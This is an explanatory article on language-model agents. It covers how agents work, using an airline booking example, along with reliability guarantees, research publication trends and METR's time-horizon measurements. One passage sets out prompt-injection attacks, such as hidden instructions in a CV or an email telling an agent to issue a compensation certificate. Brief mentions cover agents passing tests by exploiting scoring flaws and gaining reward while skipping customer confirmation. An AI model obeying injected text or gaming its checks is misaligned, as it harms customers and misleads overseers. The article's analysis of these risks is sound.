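# Agentic AI: why machine-learning research has turned to systems that act, and what guaranteeing their behaviour would require

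## Systems that act, and what it means to guarantee their behaviour

In machine learning, an "AI agent" now usually means a system in which a language model repeatedly chooses an action, carries it out through software tools and observes the result. A chatbot produces text for a person to read, while an agent can also send an email, edit a file or cancel a flight. Companies already use agents to write code, process documents and serve customers. The word "agent" is older than language models and also covers chess engines, self-driving cars and rule-based automation, which sense and act in a loop too. Language models made agents more general, because the same model can work in an airline's booking system or a code repository, depending on which tools somebody connects to it.

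That generality makes an agent's behaviour hard to predict, and therefore hard to guarantee. A guarantee for an agent is a claim about the limits of its behaviour, together with the assumptions and evidence behind that claim. Engineers, vendors and regulators make such claims with very different strengths, and it is easy to mistake one kind for another.

### How an agent works

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, count a system as an agent only if it runs in a loop, in which it plans how to make progress, acts through its tools, observes the outcome and starts again. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) counts any AI system with tools for taking actions. The stricter definition is more useful for thinking about guarantees, because in a loop the result of each action becomes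 part of the input from which the model chooses the next.

The model only produces text. The harness, the ordinary software around the model, does the rest by passing it information, running its requests and enforcing limits. When the model writes a tool call, a structured request that names an operation and its inputs, the harness runs the operation and adds the result to the model's next input. Reid and colleagues use "harness" only for the part that drives this loop and call the added tools and memory a "scaffold", but many engineers use the two words interchangeably.

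*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), for example, tests an agent on an airline's customer service, using an invented database of 500 users, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. The agent has 13 tools. Six change the database by booking or cancelling a reservation, sending a compensation certificate, or updating flights, bags or passengers. The others look things up, do arithmetic or transfer the customer to a human. A written policy sets the airline's rules. Later tests of customer-service agents have kept this arrangement of tools, database, policy and simulated customer, as *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) describes.

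Suppose a customer of this booking agent wants to fly a day later than planned.

1. The harness gives the model the policy, the list of tools and the customer's message. The model's first output is a question, because the policy requires a user ID and a reservation number before any change.
2. The customer supplies both. The model emits a tool call, `get_reservation_details`, with the reservation number. The harness runs it and returns the record, which is the observation: a basic economy ticket, bought five hours ago.
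3. Under the policy nobody can change the flights on a basic economy ticket, but a customer can cancel any reservation within 24 hours of booking. The model therefore offers to cancel and rebook, lists the details and asks for an explicit yes, which the policy demands before any change to the database.
4. The customer agrees. The model searches for seats on the new date, then calls `cancel_reservation` and, once the harness returns a success message, `book_reservation`.
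5. The model writes a closing message, with a note that the refund will arrive in five to seven business days, and the loop ends.

The full sequence of actions and observations is the agent's trajectory on that task.

The airline's software enforces only part of the policy. If the agent tries to book with a payment method that isn't in the customer's profile, the software returns an error. It doesn't check the cancellation rules, so `cancel_reservation` works even on a ticket that the policy forbids cancelling. The policy includes a warning that the agent must apply these rules itself before calling the tool.

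### Wrong answers and wrong actions

Suppose a customer whose plans have changed wants to cancel a non-refundable economy ticket, bought three days ago without insurance. A chatbot that says the ticket is refundable gives the customer a wrong answer, while an agent that cancels it changes the airline's records, releases the seat and starts a refund. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Designing for Doubt*, call the chatbot's mistake informational and the agent's operational. They argue that the two differ not only in severity, because the effects of an action persist after the conversation ends.

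They also describe chatbot errors as visible and recoverable, which is too generous, because a customer who asks about a fare rule usually cannot tell when the reply is wrong. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, cite *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a 2024 British Columbia tribunal case over inaccurate information the airline's chatbot had given about bereavement fares. Still, a wrong answer does harm through what a person decides to do next, and that person has at least a chance to check it first, while a wrong action does harm without that step.

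Some actions are also hard or impossible to undo. *Revisable by Design* (2026) separates an agent's context, which the harness can always roll back by cutting off the latest text, from the state of the outside world, which it can roll back only in part. The paper sorts actions by how far they can be reversed, from those that change nothing, through those whose effect can be reversed exactly, to those for which no compensation exists or the cost is prohibitive. For the booking agent, looking up a reservation changes nothing, and a changed passenger name can be changed back. But the policy doesn't let customers remove a checked bag once they have added it, and a cancelled seat may belong to someone else by the time anyone notices the error. Of the 435 works in the survey *Always-On Agents* (2026), only 27 offer any mechanism for reversing the effects of a bad record, and mechanisms that cover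 outside effects such as payments are rarer still.

How much irreversibility matters depends on the work. Anthropic sampled 998,481 tool calls by its customers' agents and classed 0.8% of them as apparently irreversible. Claude, the company's own model, labelled each call without seeing the rest of the sequence. Nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, where an earlier version of a file is usually available. The irreversible share would presumably be much larger for an agent that handles cancellations all day.

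Later steps build on earlier ones, so errors spread along a trajectory. If the model misreads the booking time in step 2 and mistakes a three-day-old ticket for a new one, it can carry out every later step correctly and still cancel a ticket it should have left alone. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian add that an agent typically keeps no record of what it guessed and gives nobody a chance to object before it acts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Reid and colleagues cite, found that people have fewer opportunities to intervene when an agent goes wrong.

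In Anthropic's sample, 73% of tool calls appeared to have a human in the loop in some way, though the company could not see every safeguard its customers had in place. But a person's approval can be a weak check if they don't know the rules, as with the airline customer who says yes in step 4. Yao and colleagues observed this problem in a companion test involving an online shop, where the policy allowed only one exchange call per order. The simulated customer wanted to exchange two items but, unaware of the limit, approved an exchange of one, which used up the order's only exchange call.

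Outsiders can also influence an agent through what it reads. In prompt injection, someone places text in a web page, email or other material, and the model treats that text as instructions. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C compares this with SQL injection, an older attack that inserts commands into a database query. Programmers can stop SQL injection because a database engine can keep commands apart from data. A language model makes no such distinction, because it only predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far. David C therefore thinks it very possible that nobody will ever fully prevent prompt injection.

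His example is a job applicant who hides in a CV the instruction to approve it for interview. The booking agent would face the same problem if it read a forwarded email with a hidden line telling it to issue a compensation certificate. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with five other cyber-security agencies, lists web search results as another route for such instructions. For the worst case, David C advises designers to imagine that the attacker has direct access to every tool the agent can call, which here includes those for cancellations and certificates.

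### What a reliability claim has to fix

Reliability is how dependably a system does what it should, without unacceptable side effects, over repeated use under stated conditions. Pan and colleagues, who approach AI from reliability engineering, describe a triangle of failure definition, operating conditions and evidence. A reliability claim that lacks any of the three has no definite meaning. For example, "The booking agent is 99% reliable" could be true for one set of customers and one definition of failure, but false if either changes.

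Failure is harder to define than it seems. τ-bench counts a task as a success if the final database matches the one correct outcome and the agent's messages contain the information the customer needed. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can therefore break the policy by acting without the customer's explicit yes and still be counted as successful. Pan and colleagues would call that a failure, because their definition covers unauthorised actions and other unacceptable processes as well as wrong outcomes.

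An agent can also fail by not acting. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian report Zhu and colleagues' (2026) finding that an agent returning only empty responses scored 38% on τ-bench, presumably because many tasks should leave the database unchanged. An airline writing a specification, a precise statement of what the agent must and must not do, therefore has to decide whether a needless transfer to a human counts as a failure. Pan and colleagues count a transfer as reliable behaviour when the system has detected that its own reasoning is incomplete or unsupported.

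Failures also differ in size. Pan and colleagues offer a simple measure of risk,

$$R \approx P(\text{violation}) \times \mathbb{E}[\text{severity} \mid \text{violation}],$$

that is, the chance of a violation times its average severity when one occurs. An unearned $50 certificate and a family holiday cancelled the night before departure are one violation each. With agents, they note, most failures are harmless and a few are catastrophic, so the average severity depends heavily on events that a short test may never produce.

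The operating conditions are the users, inputs, tools and permissions that the claim covers. Pan and colleagues call these conditions the operational envelope, and include expected changes and deliberate attacks in it. The conditions in τ-bench are narrow. Another language model, GPT-4, plays the customer, and Yao and colleagues revised each customer's instructions until they were sure that only one outcome was correct. Real customers are often vague, and some are dishonest. A result from the 50 airline tasks applies to a live service only if real customers' requests are hard in the same ways as the simulated ones.

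Evidence about a system's behaviour comes from tests before release and monitoring afterwards. Pan and colleagues hold that this evidence supports claims only about the exact configuration that produced it, so after a change to the prompt, the policy, the model or a tool, someone has to document the change and repeat the affected tests. For example, an airline that relaxes its cancellation rules during a snowstorm is running a slightly different system from the one it tested. Researchers often run each task several times because one success is weak evidence that the next attempt will succeed. In older industries, engineers combine many kinds of evidence in an assurance case, a written, structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

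### Four kinds of guarantee

One rule is enough to tell the four kinds apart. The booking agent may cancel an economy ticket only if the customer bought it within the last 24 hours, the airline cancelled the flight, or travel insurance covers the customer's reason for cancelling. A cancellation that breaks this rule is a forbidden cancellation.

A proof under stated assumptions rules the event out. For the booking agent it might run: if the database records are correct, and every cancellation passes through the one tool that the proof covers, then no output of the model can lead to a forbidden cancellation. *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (2026) sets out a general form. It models the agent's surroundings as a transition system

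$$\Sigma = \langle S_{\text{ver}}, \mathcal{A}, \delta, s_0, \Phi_{\text{safe}} \rangle,$$

made up of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule $\delta$ that gives the next state after each action, a starting state $s_0$ and a logical condition $\Phi_{\text{safe}}$. A state $s$ is secure exactly when it satisfies the condition, written $s \models \Phi_{\text{safe}}$. The proof has to show that the agent can never reach a state that violates it.

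For the airline, $\Phi_{\text{safe}}$ is the cancellation rule in logical notation. The natural target for such a proof is a reference monitor, a program outside the model that checks every proposed action against a policy before the action runs, because the result then holds whatever text the model produces. The proof covers only the stated condition, so an agent that satisfies it could still cancel a refundable ticket that belongs to the wrong customer.

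A probability bound limits how likely an event is without ruling it out. For example, tests might show with 95% confidence that fewer than one cancellation request in a thousand leads to a forbidden cancellation, provided that future requests arrive independently from the same population as the test requests and that the model, tools and policy stay fixed. The 95% refers to the method used to calculate the bound, which gives a false bound at most one time in twenty.

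These guarantees depend heavily on their conditions. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) proposes bounds of this type and concedes that someone must derive the probabilities again, from new records of the agent at work, whenever the model changes. The paper also argues that a model's random variation from run to run rules out the usual assumption of independent, identically distributed trials. That doesn't seem to follow, since throws of a die also vary randomly and still satisfy the assumption. A better reason to doubt the assumption is that failures can share a cause. The paper mentions one such case, in which the same model proposes a cancellation and checks it, so a single flaw can make both steps fail.

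A measured failure frequency describes only the period in which it was measured. Suppose that the agent handled 40,000 cancellation requests in March and that auditors found 12 forbidden cancellations. If the auditors caught them all, the frequency for March is 0.03%, but we can apply it to April only if we assume that April will be similar. The number of requests matters as much as the number of failures. Pan and colleagues show why with records from self-driving cars on trial in California between December 2017 and November 2019. Waymo's cars dropped out of autonomous mode 224 times and Zoox's only 58 times, but Waymo's rate was 0.083 per thousand miles and Zoox's was 0.593, about seven times as high. Similarly, a list of an agent's failures doesn't show how often it fails unless the list includes the number of tasks it attempted.

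The remaining kind of guarantee makes someone answerable for the agent's errors but does not limit how often they occur. For the booking agent, a named manager is responsible for the refund process, each cancellation leaves a record of what authorised it, and the airline compensates any customer whose trip the agent wrongly cancels. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies advise organisations to define legal accountability and risk ownership for their agents in advance. They describe a case in which several agents jointly approve an incorrect payment, and nobody can establish which component or design choice caused the error because the logs are fragmented.

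Technical records can help here. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) presents a cryptographic record for when an agent has halted and a person must decide what happens next. Nobody can restart the agent anonymously, and the person who signs cannot later deny having signed. The record proves who took control and on what evidence, but not that the person decided well. Any effect on the agent's own behaviour is indirect. A manager who must answer for forbidden cancellations has a reason to restrict which tickets the agent can cancel.

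## What the publication record shows about the turn to agents

Research on agents has grown quickly since the start of 2025 by every available count. Estimates of its share of papers at the main machine-learning conferences range from about 7% to 60%, mostly because the people counting define "agent" differently.

The most detailed evidence of growth is a topic model of 105,983 papers that researchers posted between January 2025 and March 2026 on arXiv, a site for sharing papers before peer review. *AI Research Is Eating Itself*, a blog post signed only "Summer", describes the results, and *The Pulse of AI Research*, a companion presentation, gives each topic's share. The model starts from a table $X$ with a row for each abstract and a column for each of 12,000 words and two-word phrases. It looks for two smaller tables, with no negative entries, whose product comes close to the original:

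$$X \approx WH.$$

Each of the 20 rows of $H$ is a topic, a group of terms that tend to occur together. Nobody chooses the topics beforehand. The matrix $W$ gives the weight of each topic in each abstract.

The topic centred on "agent", "agents" and "multi agent" grew from 4.2% to 7.9% of papers, or about 0.23 percentage points a month, the steepest rise of any topic. Reasoning grew slightly faster in relative terms, from 2.2% to 4.3%. The post's figure of 1.78-fold growth for agents compares how often the term appeared in the last three months with the first three. By the same measure, "reasoning" grew 1.76-fold and "world model", a term for a system that predicts how its surroundings will change, grew 2.08-fold.

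### What counts as an agent paper

Before 2025, agents were barely a distinct research topic. Xia, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing 16,193 LLM Papers for Fun and Profits*, sorted the language-model papers from 77 computer-science conferences between 2019 and 2024 into 50 clusters. No general agent cluster reached the top ten at any of the three main machine-learning conferences: ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations), ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) and NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems). The nearest cluster was robotics, with 51 papers at NeurIPS over the six years.

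The 60% figure is close to useless as a count of papers on language-model agents. It comes from PaperAgent's *NeurIPS 2025 Insights*, which puts 3,602 of 5,984 papers under "agent and embodied intelligence". A paper can fall into several categories, so the shares add up to 279%. The agent category also includes robotics, multimodal perception and reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which "agent" has long meant any program that learns by acting, including one that plays a video game.

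PIRA Blog's *What ICLR 2026 Is Really About* (2026) gives a better estimate, finding signs of agents in 1,533 of 5,410 posters. That poster total is slightly higher than the 5,355 accepted papers reported by ICLR (2026). Only 750 posters involve language models together with agents or tool use, so about half of the agent posters seem to concern other kinds of agents.

Counting by title gives a lower figure. Of the first 227 research papers on ICML's 2026 list, excluding position papers (which argue for a view), 16 have "agent" in the title. This count leaves out some relevant work, such as *CausalArmor*, a defence against prompt injection.

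| Papers | What counts as an agent paper | Share |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2025 (PaperAgent) | Agents, robotics, reinforcement learning and more | 60% |
| ICLR 2026 (PIRA Blog) | Any sign of agents | 28% |
| ICLR 2026 (PIRA Blog) | Language models together with agents or tool use | 14% |
| Preprints, early 2026 (*The Pulse of AI Research*) | Topic built around the word "agent" | 8% |
| ICML 2026, 227 titles (ICML) | "Agent" in the title | 7% |

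It seems reasonable to estimate that between 7% and 15% of machine-learning papers in 2026 are about language-model agents. The latest annual survey from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, the *AI Index Report 2026*, does not narrow this range, because its counts by topic stop at 2024 and its nearest category is "multi-agent systems", a field much older than language models.

Workshops, which researchers propose on subjects they want to discuss, lean further towards agents. Neu and Paquette report in *Announcing the ICML 2026 Workshops and Affinity Workshops* that at least 60 of 247 proposals had some variation of "agentic AI" in the title. They accepted only a handful of these, to leave space for other subjects. In the NeurIPS (2026) list of accepted workshops, 22 of 102 titles contain "agent" or "agentic".

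Patents show the same growth and the same trouble with definitions. In July 2026, Axios' *Patents for AI agents accelerate* reported IFI CLAIMS data in which agentic AI made up 15% of AI patents worldwide, up from 7% in the data company's previous analysis. Generative AI, which produces text, images or code, made up 16%. IFI CLAIMS's earlier *Tracking the evolution of AI with patents* described agentic AI as a subset of generative AI. If the new figures use the same definition, nearly every generative AI patent would be agentic, which is hard to believe.

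Other counts don't fit these shares either. According to a World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) report, as summarised in Finnegan's *AI Patent Surge Signals Broader Global and Industrial Reach* (2026), all of generative AI accounts for only 8.7% of AI patents. WIPO counts published patent families while IFI counts grants, so their figures needn't match, but a gap this wide suggests that they also define their categories differently. WIPO still describes agentic AI as "a nascent field".

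Axios reports that US applications for agentic patents rose 40% in 2025, while IFI CLAIMS's *AI Patents Break 100,000 Grants Milestone* (2026) reports a 14% rise in US agentic grants. Applications better reflect recent work because patents are usually granted years after filing. But patents are a poor guide to who leads in agents. OpenAI filed 27 US applications in 2025 and Anthropic filed seven, while Samsung filed 682.

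### New research or new labels

Some of this growth reflects a change of vocabulary. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) searched Google Scholar for papers that mention "AI agent" or "agentic AI" and found more than twice as many in 2025 as in the previous five years combined. Before 2025, many researchers doing similar work would have written "tool use" or "language model", so the search partly measures the spread of the two newer terms. Neu and Paquette noticed that many of the agentic workshop proposals overlapped in their titles, aims and even invited speakers, which is consistent with a fashion.

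Records for software engineering cover a longer period. The blog Shape of Code (2026) searched 15,899 preprints in the field and found that 70% of the newest mention language models, AI or agents in the title or abstract. But titles that name language models seem to have peaked around the end of 2024. The blog's explanation is that authors move to another term once the old one is no longer new enough to attract attention.

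The topic model gives a rough idea of how much of the rise in agent papers could be due to relabelling. The agent topic gained 3.7 percentage points, while the general topic of language models lost 1.7, falling from 8.9% to 7.2%. Even if that whole decline came from papers being relabelled as agent research, it would explain less than half of the rise. Papers may also have moved from other topics, but the obvious candidate, reinforcement learning, grew as well.

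A different objection is that reasoning, or working out multi-step problems, remains at least as central as agents. The conference counts support this. Among the language-model posters at ICLR, 941 concern reasoning and 750 concern agents, and in the ICML sample, 20 titles contain "reason" and 16 contain "agent". None of the eight most common author keywords in Paper Copilot's *ICLR 2026 Venue Overview* refers to agents either, but this is weak evidence because the list counts "LLM", "LLMs" and "Large Language Model" separately and could split agent keywords in the same way.

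AI's results in mathematics, often cited as proof that reasoning still drives the field, do show how much reasoning matters, but they aren't evidence against the turn to agents. A tutorial on the 2026 programme of ICML describes systems that reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad with proofs written for Lean, a program that checks each step. A system that writes a proof, runs Lean, reads the error message and tries again is an agent, so a paper about it could fairly be labelled "reasoning" or "agents".

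### Why research turned to agents

Language-model agents existed before the surge. In October 2022 Shunyu Yao and colleagues introduced ReAct, a way of prompting a model to alternate between written reasoning and actions such as looking something up. In spring 2023 AutoGPT, a program that let a model set its own subtasks and work through them, became very popular with programmers, although it often got stuck in loops. *LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems for Code Generation* (2026), a review, found no studies of code-writing agents from 2022 and 11 from 2023. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, the first widely used reasoning model, trained to work through a problem at length before answering.

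**Training on checkable tasks.** Reid and colleagues credit much of the later progress to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program, rather than a person, scores each attempt at a task. Earlier training relied mainly on imitation. Somebody had to demonstrate a task step by step, and the demonstrations rarely showed how to recover from the model's own mistakes. With a program that can check the result, nobody has to demonstrate or grade the steps. For the airline's booking agent, one round of training could work like this:

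1. The model attempts the same booking task eight times. Its choices vary at random, so the eight trajectories differ.
2. A program compares each final database with the correct one and gives a reward $r_i$ of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.
3. The training algorithm compares each reward with the group's average $\bar r$, scaled by the standard deviation $\sigma_r$. In one common method, known as GRPO, the result is the advantage of attempt $i$:

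$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma_r}.$$

4. The algorithm adjusts the model so that the text it wrote in attempts with a positive advantage, including its tool calls, becomes more likely, and the text in the others less likely.

If two of the eight attempts succeed, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each success has an advantage of about 1.7 and each failure about −0.6. If all eight fail, every reward equals the average, so the model learns nothing from the task. This may be why the method improved agents little in 2023, when models rarely finished a long task even once.

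If this account is right, agents should have improved first where software can check the work, and they did. Reid and colleagues date the rapid gains, particularly in software engineering, from late 2024. In that field, tests run automatically and reveal errors quickly. They find that agents struggle most in fields such as law, where only a qualified person can judge the result, and in long-term planning, where nobody knows the best plan. The same method works for mathematics, which would explain why reasoning papers multiplied alongside agent papers.

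The method makes success more likely but does not limit what an agent may do, and it rewards only what the checker can detect. For example, a model trained against τ-bench's check would receive the full reward even if it never asked for the customer's explicit confirmation.

Solved benchmarks are a weaker explanation for the turn to agents. According to The Decoder's *Stanford's AI Index 2026 shows rapid progress, growing safety concerns*, models now beat human baselines on doctoral-level science questions and competition mathematics, which left researchers less to measure on the older tests. But if that had pushed them out of reasoning, its share of papers should have fallen, and it nearly doubled. Agent tests are also close to being solved, with scores on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a system can fix real software faults, rising from 60% to nearly 100%. Solved benchmarks probably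 pushed researchers towards harder problems in both areas.

Companies clearly see appeal in delegating work to agents. Staufer and colleagues cite a McKinsey survey from mid-2025 in which 62% of respondents said their organisations were at least experimenting with agents, though they warn that such reports are prone to hype and conflicts of interest. In company talks at ICML in 2026, the trading firm Jump Trading presented agents that search market data, and Xiaomi showed one that operates a phone. Xiaomi's MiMo team, which develops language models, told the conference that the competitive frontier "has shifted from single-turn reasoning to sustained autonomous execution". Because the team has a commercial interest in this view, its statement is better evidence of what companies are building than of what researchers find important.

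Demand alone doesn't explain the timing, because companies wanted to automate office work long before 2025. Demand also reaches most researchers only indirectly. By Stanford HAI's count, academic institutions produced 68% of AI publications in 2024 and companies about 11%. Through funding, jobs and cheap access to models, demand more likely determined where researchers applied agents once training had made them useful.

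**Failures in use.** Agents that misbehaved after release (a later section describes some cases) gave researchers new questions about security and oversight. Recent workshops reflect this. *Agents in the Wild: Safety, Security, and Beyond* had its second edition at ICML in July 2026 and has its third at NeurIPS in December. *Agentic AI in the Wild* (2025), the announcement of a workshop at ICLR 2026, asks whether people can count on agents to get delegated tasks right. But it describes hallucination, the production of false statements, as the critical failure, and chatbots also hallucinate. Safety work is also too small a part of the total to account for the rise.

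### More capable agents or better-limited ones

Most agent research still tries to make agents do more. None of the 16 agent papers in the ICML sample mentions safety, security, reliability or verification in its title. Their topics include training agents in simulated environments, giving them memory, coordinating several of them, and benchmarking how well they code or search the literature. Titles understate the amount of work on limiting agents, as *CausalArmor* shows, but hardly by enough to make such work the majority.

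Of the 2,260 language-model posters at ICLR, 225 deal directly with safety, jailbreaks (tricks that make a model ignore its restrictions) or deliberate attempts to provoke failures. That is less than a third of the number that deal with agents. PIRA Blog argues that agent papers at ICLR increasingly resemble security papers, with prompt injection, misuse of tools and monitoring as recurring subjects, but it doesn't count how many are about security.

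Safety is more prominent in workshops. At ICML, four of the eight workshops with agents in the title also mention safety, failure or uncertainty there. At NeurIPS, four of the 22 mention safety, reliability, verification or trust. Neu and Paquette chose a few ICML workshops from at least 60 proposals on agentic AI, so the ICML figure may be a better guide to their view of what the field needs than to what most of its members do.

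Reviews of the literature suggest that the work on limits is substantial but small by comparison. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026) collected 262 papers on validating agentic systems, up to March 2026, while the agent topic's average share in the topic model implies roughly 6,000 agent papers in 15 months. The comparison is crude because the review covers different databases and was not meant to be exhaustive. The choice of database also matters a great deal within the review. Papers on regulation make up 13.4% of its collection, but only 3.9% without the 110 papers found solely through IEEE, an engineering publisher.

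Much of the safety work also measures failures without ruling any out. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) found 80 benchmarks of agent safety and security and sorts them by the policy each sets for the agent. Some set no policy, some give only general goals, such as protecting the customer's privacy, and some set requirements precise enough for a program to check. Only the last kind could serve as the specification for a proof. Researchers who want to limit an agent's behaviour have to write down exactly what it must not do, while those with a better agent can run it on an existing benchmark, which may partly explain the imbalance.

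Companies publish even less about the limits of their products. Only four of the 30 widely used agents that Staufer and colleagues examined came with a safety evaluation of the agent itself. They found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety-related entries in their index.

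## Tests of how much work agents can complete

The most widely cited measure of what agents can do is the time horizon, which comes from METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI models. An agent's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which METR predicts the agent will succeed with a given probability. In under four years, the time horizon of the best agents has risen from a few minutes to about a working week.

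The time horizon describes only how hard the tasks are, though people often take it for the time an agent can work unattended. When an agent finishes a task, it is typically several times faster than a person. People also often mistake a long horizon for a sign that an agent is dependable.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure.

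1. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity to attempt each task against the clock. The length of the task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so successes after one hour and after four hours give a length of two hours.
2. An agent attempts the same task six times, with roughly the same instructions and tools, and a program marks each run as a pass or a fail. Reviewers then look for runs that passed by exploiting a flaw in the scoring.
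3. METR fits an S-shaped logistic curve to the results for all tasks. In the notation of Alexander Barry's March 2026 analysis for METR, the chance that the agent succeeds at a task of length $t$ is

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\ln h - \ln t)}},$$

where the fit chooses $h$ and $\beta$ to make the observed passes and failures as likely as possible.

4. The horizons come from the fitted curve. When $t = h$ the chance is one half, so $h$ is the 50% horizon. The slope $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. For any success rate $p$, the horizon is

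$$t_p = h\left(\frac{1}{p} - 1\right)^{1/\beta},$$

which for 80% gives $h \times (1/4)^{1/\beta}$.

The curve uses the logarithm of task length, so going from one minute to two counts as the same increase in difficulty as going from four hours to eight.

METR's January 2026 test suite has 228 tasks, such as writing a function or training a classifier, and the longest take a person about 30 hours. The times come from people who were new to each task, so METR suggests thinking of a two-hour task as one that a new hire or a freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who already knows the project would usually be faster.

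### Growth up to November 2026

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives horizons for models up to Claude Opus 4.5, and Barry's analysis adds Opus 4.6. The latest figure comes second-hand from Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), which takes it from the news site The Information and doesn't give the success rate, presumably 50%.

| Model | 50% horizon | Source |
|---|---|---|
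| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | METR |
| o3 | 2 hours 1 minute | METR |
| GPT-5 | 3 hours 34 minutes | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 hours 20 minutes | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 hours 59 minutes | METR |
| GPT-6 Astra | about a working week | Faisal |

These figures are much less precise than they look. For example, the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.5 runs from 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes.

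METR first estimated, in March 2025, that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. With the larger suite of January 2026, the doubling time was 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. Faisal reports a doubling time of about 3.6 months (roughly 110 days) from METR's November 2026 update. These estimates all show very fast growth, but they cover different periods and tasks, so comparing them can't show whether it is speeding up or slowing down.

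Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present the update in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. They also warn in the title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, including some that depend on judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an article in MIT Technology Review, models had to design new tests of AI systems in one task, and METR's researchers considered none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

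This pattern fits Reid and colleagues' account of why agents improved first on work that a program can check.

Measurement became harder because the tasks were becoming too short to test the models. By May 2026 METR warned that its figures above 16 hours were unreliable. People had been timed on only five of the 31 tasks rated at eight hours or more, and METR had estimated the lengths of the rest. A METR employee had already predicted in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that colleagues might struggle to write software tasks long enough to keep testing models through the year. The horizon of a working week therefore depends mostly on the new tasks, and Newsroom America describes their lengths as estimates too.

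For some of the newest models, METR has relied on other evidence. METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks that a program can check. It based this judgment mainly on a single task, a version of a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, and on information from Anthropic.

### From 50% to 99%

Knowing the task length at which an agent fails half the time does little to help an airline that wants its booking agent to be right 99% of the time. METR's formula can seemingly convert that length into the one at which the agent would succeed 99% of the time.

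METR's first published figures for Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, were a 50% horizon of 14.5 hours (870 minutes) and an 80% horizon of 63 minutes. These two numbers determine the slope:

$$\frac{63}{870} = \left(\frac{1}{4}\right)^{1/\beta}, \qquad \beta = \frac{\ln 4}{\ln(870/63)} \approx 0.53.$$

For a success rate of 99%, the term $1/p - 1$ is $1/99$, so

$$t_{0.99} = 870 \times \left(\frac{1}{99}\right)^{1/0.528} \approx 0.14 \text{ minutes},$$

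or about nine seconds. Taken literally, a model that can do nearly two days of office work half the time is 99% reliable only on tasks that take a person as long as reading a sentence.

METR corrected those figures in March. Its fitting procedure had penalized steep slopes, which made every curve too shallow. Without the penalty, the 50% horizon fell to 11 hours 59 minutes. Barry's analysis implies an 80% horizon of a little over an hour. If it was 70 minutes, the slope is about 0.60 and the 99% horizon is 19 seconds. An 80% horizon of 65 minutes would give a 99% horizon of 15 seconds, and 75 minutes would give 24 seconds. The correction therefore roughly doubled the 99% horizon, although it lowered the 50% horizon by 17%.

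None of these results is a measurement. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short. Such tasks are hard to design, it is hard to measure how long people take to do them, and a few broken ones would change the estimate. METR expects horizons at high success rates to grow at a similar pace to the 50% and 80% horizons, whose trends are very similar. That is plausible, but nobody has tested it.

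Barry's analysis also shows how little the data constrain this end of the curve. Barry changed the results for Opus 4.6 so that it passed every run on tasks shorter than 15 minutes. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though the altered results were strictly better, and the 80% horizon rose to just over two hours. From these two values, the formula gives a 99% horizon of about four minutes, although the altered results contain no failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes.

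The extrapolation also depends heavily on the slope, which is poorly known. Barry found that a single slope shared by all models predicted unseen results better than a separate slope for each, so much of the apparent difference between models' slopes is probably noise. Using a logistic curve also means assuming that success approaches 100% as tasks get shorter. Barry cites research in which people fail 0.5% to 1% of trivial tasks. An agent that failed slightly more than 1% of tasks, however short, would have no 99% horizon.

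The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons is better supported, because METR has many results in that range. For Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon is about ten times as long as the 80% horizon. Barry's alternative curves lower recent 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise 80% horizons by up to 100%, but even the largest of both changes would leave the 50% horizon more than three times as long. A company that needs four successes in five should therefore expect to delegate tasks much shorter than the headline 50% horizon.

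### What re-analysis changes

METR's curve assumes that each doubling of a task's length makes it harder for an AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this on METR's 228 tasks and 26 models. They replaced the straight line with a flexible curve $f$, the same for every model:

$$\ln\frac{p_j(t)}{1 - p_j(t)} = \alpha_j - \beta f(\log_2 t).$$

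Here $\alpha_j$ is the ability of model $j$, and $f$ converts human time into difficulty for an AI. $f$ can take any shape as long as longer tasks don't become easier on average. A more elaborate version also allows tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty and related tasks to resemble each other. Both versions predicted results on unseen groups of tasks better than the straight line did on all 12 measures.

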